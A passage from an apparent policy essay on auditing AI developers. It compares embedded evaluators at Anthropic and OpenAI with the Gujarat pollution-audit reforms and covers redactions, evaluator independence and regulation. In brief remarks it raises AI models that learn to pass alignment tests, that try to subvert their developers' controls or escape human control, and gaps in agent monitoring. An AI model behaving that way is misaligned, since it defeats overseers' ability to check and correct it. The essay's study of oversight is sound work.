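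Checking a fifth of the readings is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If each reading has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance that someone will measure at least one of them again.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants audited under the new rules, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had good reason to cut pollution, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for severe violations and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

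Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. Their honesty depended a good deal on who had hired them, which matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by pointing to its staff's integrity.

Every treated plant got all of the changes, so the experiment can't show which ones caused the improvement. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support each other. Repeat checks do little good if auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The experiment also mostly corrected deliberate falsehoods, since auditors know when they have written down a number without taking a sample. It is weaker evidence about evaluators who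 sincerely give a company the benefit of the doubt.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it. The problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wants developers to use embedded evaluators, members of an outside organisation with access similar to an employee's.

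In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic moved first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR now has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

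A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce and the interpretability start-up Goodfire. The table summarises the terms, and in every case the developer chose the evaluator.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What limits its reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
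| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
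| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Outside evaluators differ in whether they take money from the developers they assess. METR took none from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the individual staff who take part, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's general policy, set out in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), is to offer every outside assessor compensation that never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it.

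These terms are better than the earlier ones. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. Its communications and legal team still had to approve the text of METR's June 2026 report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Apollo's new agreement rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

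The access at OpenAI is still much narrower than Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointing out that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage the worried employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought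 the programme fell short of the pledge and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

### A report with most of its evidence missing

METR had deep access for its first major report from inside Anthropic, but redactions limited what the report could show. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

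METR could state its main conclusions freely. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this report it could redact anything non-public, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to set categories. The work began in August, which may explain why the broader terms applied. Later reports will show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower ones.

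A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the missing material. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

So readers who once had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR. That is an improvement if METR is willing to contradict the company, and there is some evidence that it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by then. METR and another outside researcher also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. A finding that a company should not release its next model would test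 METR's independence more severely than either of these cases did.

### How much of the Gujarat system AI has copied

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed in September, will soon lead to many more audits. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards. Because each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement looks a lot like the one that failed in Gujarat. The commitments alone don't settle what an auditor can see or publish, so much will depend on each contract.

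Evaluators who refuse a developer's money and rely on donors for their salaries have copied part of the central pool. Nobody has copied random assignment or routinely repeats an evaluator's measurements, and nobody could repeat them where a company has redacted the evidence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Pay for accuracy would be hardest to copy, because nobody can quickly check an estimate of whether people will lose control of an AI system, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later.

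Cotra, who studies risks from AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make safety claims in a standard form that someone could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to pass it. Cotra would rather have companies publish their evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, in which the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one. In its OpenAI pilot, for instance, Apollo will look for evidence that models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use.

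A closer copy of the Gujarat system is affordable. A levy of a tenth of one percent on Anthropic's current revenue would raise about $68 million a year. An independent office could use the money to assign qualified evaluators by lottery, bar those with a conflict, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. The main obstacle is that few people know how to do this work, so a lottery among them would be less random than it sounds.

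### The dispute over independence

Evaluators have tried to set their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluation that calls on leading developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must use a checklist to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

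The forum's most detailed critic is Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start or support evaluators, and employees move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He doubts that the evaluators pass it.

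People involved with the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. His second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes what he found there. The checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer from the company. One scientific journal, by comparison, requires authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, and the form correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

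The standard also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor's control. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. Someone with a tie to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

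Disclosure is the evaluators' main defence, and it has worked to some extent. Bak-Coleman's evidence about the job talks comes from METR's own published disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. Evaluators can also reasonably argue that few people understand these models without having worked at a developer or close to one. A strict ban on former employees would make evaluators more neutral but less knowledgeable, which can make judgments worse, as the earlier arithmetic on insiders and outsiders showed. But the need for expertise doesn't justify negotiating a job with a company while assessing it. Evaluators would lose very little expertise by adopting cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments already mention.

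The donors' influence is harder to judge. A donor who owns shares in a developer might prefer reassuring reports, but one who gives money to prevent AI disasters might prefer alarming ones. Evaluators can also have commercial reasons to find faults. Apollo, for example, offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which should appeal more to companies that worry about their existing monitors. It would help if donors disclosed their stakes in AI companies, but Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 doesn't require this.

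His objection about future access is the most serious, because refusing payment doesn't answer it. Evaluators can't work without access, and the developer decides who gets it again. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the same point about METR, whose authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Accountants would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

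In Gujarat, a plant couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. A developer could give evaluators similar protection by guaranteeing them access for two years and letting an outside arbitrator decide whether a security breach justified ending it early. Transluce has weaker protection. It can take disputes to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, but the foundation shares most of its directors with the company.

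### A standards body or a regulator

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for advanced AI. Such a body could supply the agreed methods that Cotra finds missing, and it could assign evaluators instead of letting companies choose them. Whether it would be more independent than today's evaluators depends on who pays for it and who writes the tests. Developers employ most of the relevant experts, so they could easily end up with standards that their models already meet. Without legal backing, the body could do little about a company that refused to take part.

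The European Union's AI Act is such a law. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic at its current revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission can therefore choose the evaluator and punish a company that refuses access, which no embedded evaluator can do.

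But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when much of what embedded evaluators want to see happens. A regulator's staff also have to use documents and formal requests to learn what an embedded evaluator might hear in casual conversation. The two approaches would work better together, with a standards body writing the tests, evaluators working inside the companies and a regulator acting on the results. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because accurate reports went to an authority that could punish them.

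### Approaches that no audit covers

All these audits test whether a model is dangerous or whether a company's safeguards work. They don't cover whether the company wrongly dismissed a rival method or a safety approach that would have hurt sales, so a developer could pass every audit and still be badly biased about alternatives.

Embedded evaluators could check whether research proposals that threatened a developer's main product had to meet a higher standard, because they work where the records are kept. They could draw 50 rejected proposals at random and ask what chance of success managers gave each one. Historians of other industries lacked this information about rejected ideas. Developers would probably resist, since unpublished research ideas are what they least want competitors to see, but an evaluator could publish the overall pattern without describing any idea.

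**Public money** can test neglected approaches without the developers' agreement. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funded research on mathematical safety guarantees, also put £42 million into a programme that aims to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold. That kind of advance would most threaten the developers' investments. The funding is small by comparison, since Alphabet spends as much on capital projects roughly every two and a half hours. In the United States, a federal pilot programme has lent computing power to academics since 2024, and the California law that protects AI whistleblowers also provides for planning a public computing cluster.

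A public fund could learn something useful while spending less than the developers do. Suppose it trains each rival method at three sizes, costing $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, and compares the trend in performance with that of a standard model at the same sizes. Twenty methods would cost about $220 million. If each had an independent 5% chance of proving better, the fund would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that did. It would miss any method that needs far more computing power or a new kind of chip before its advantage appears. Most of its money would also go, by design, to methods that prove no better, which is harder for a public agency to defend than for a company. The fund's reviewers might well have spent their careers on neural networks, so it should let supporters of each method do the tuning.

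**Joint experiments designed by opponents** are useful when both sides have evidence but interpret it differently. Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration. The opponents agree on a test, write down what each theory predicts, and let a neutral team collect the data. For example, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on experiments with 256 participants. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

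The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. After eight weeks of discussion, the two sides had hardly moved towards each other. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. But they got better at identifying which near-term events would change their minds. Disputes about rival methods should be easier to settle, because a test can take months rather than decades. Yann LeCun's claim about the object on the table was useful because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. A developer and a critic could agree on a hundred such claims in advance and give each side's system the same amount of computing power. The developer has less reason to take part because it already has the customers, so a public funder might have to make participation a condition of its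 contracts.

Prizes pay only for results, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess which method will work. The ARC Prize, which rewards programs that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles, limits contestants' computing power, which gives small teams a chance. In 2025 its top paper award went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, for a network with only seven million parameters. The network solved 45% of the puzzles in one version of the test, more than several of that year's large reasoning models. But it could solve only the kinds of puzzle it was trained on, so the result did not show that small networks could replace general-purpose ones.

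Prizes suit cheap ideas better than ones that need a data centre, because contestants must pay for their research before they know whether they will win. The choice of test can also favour one side. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, has since co-founded a company that pursues an alternative to simply enlarging today's models. A prize for rival methods should therefore let the developers and their critics each choose half of the tasks.
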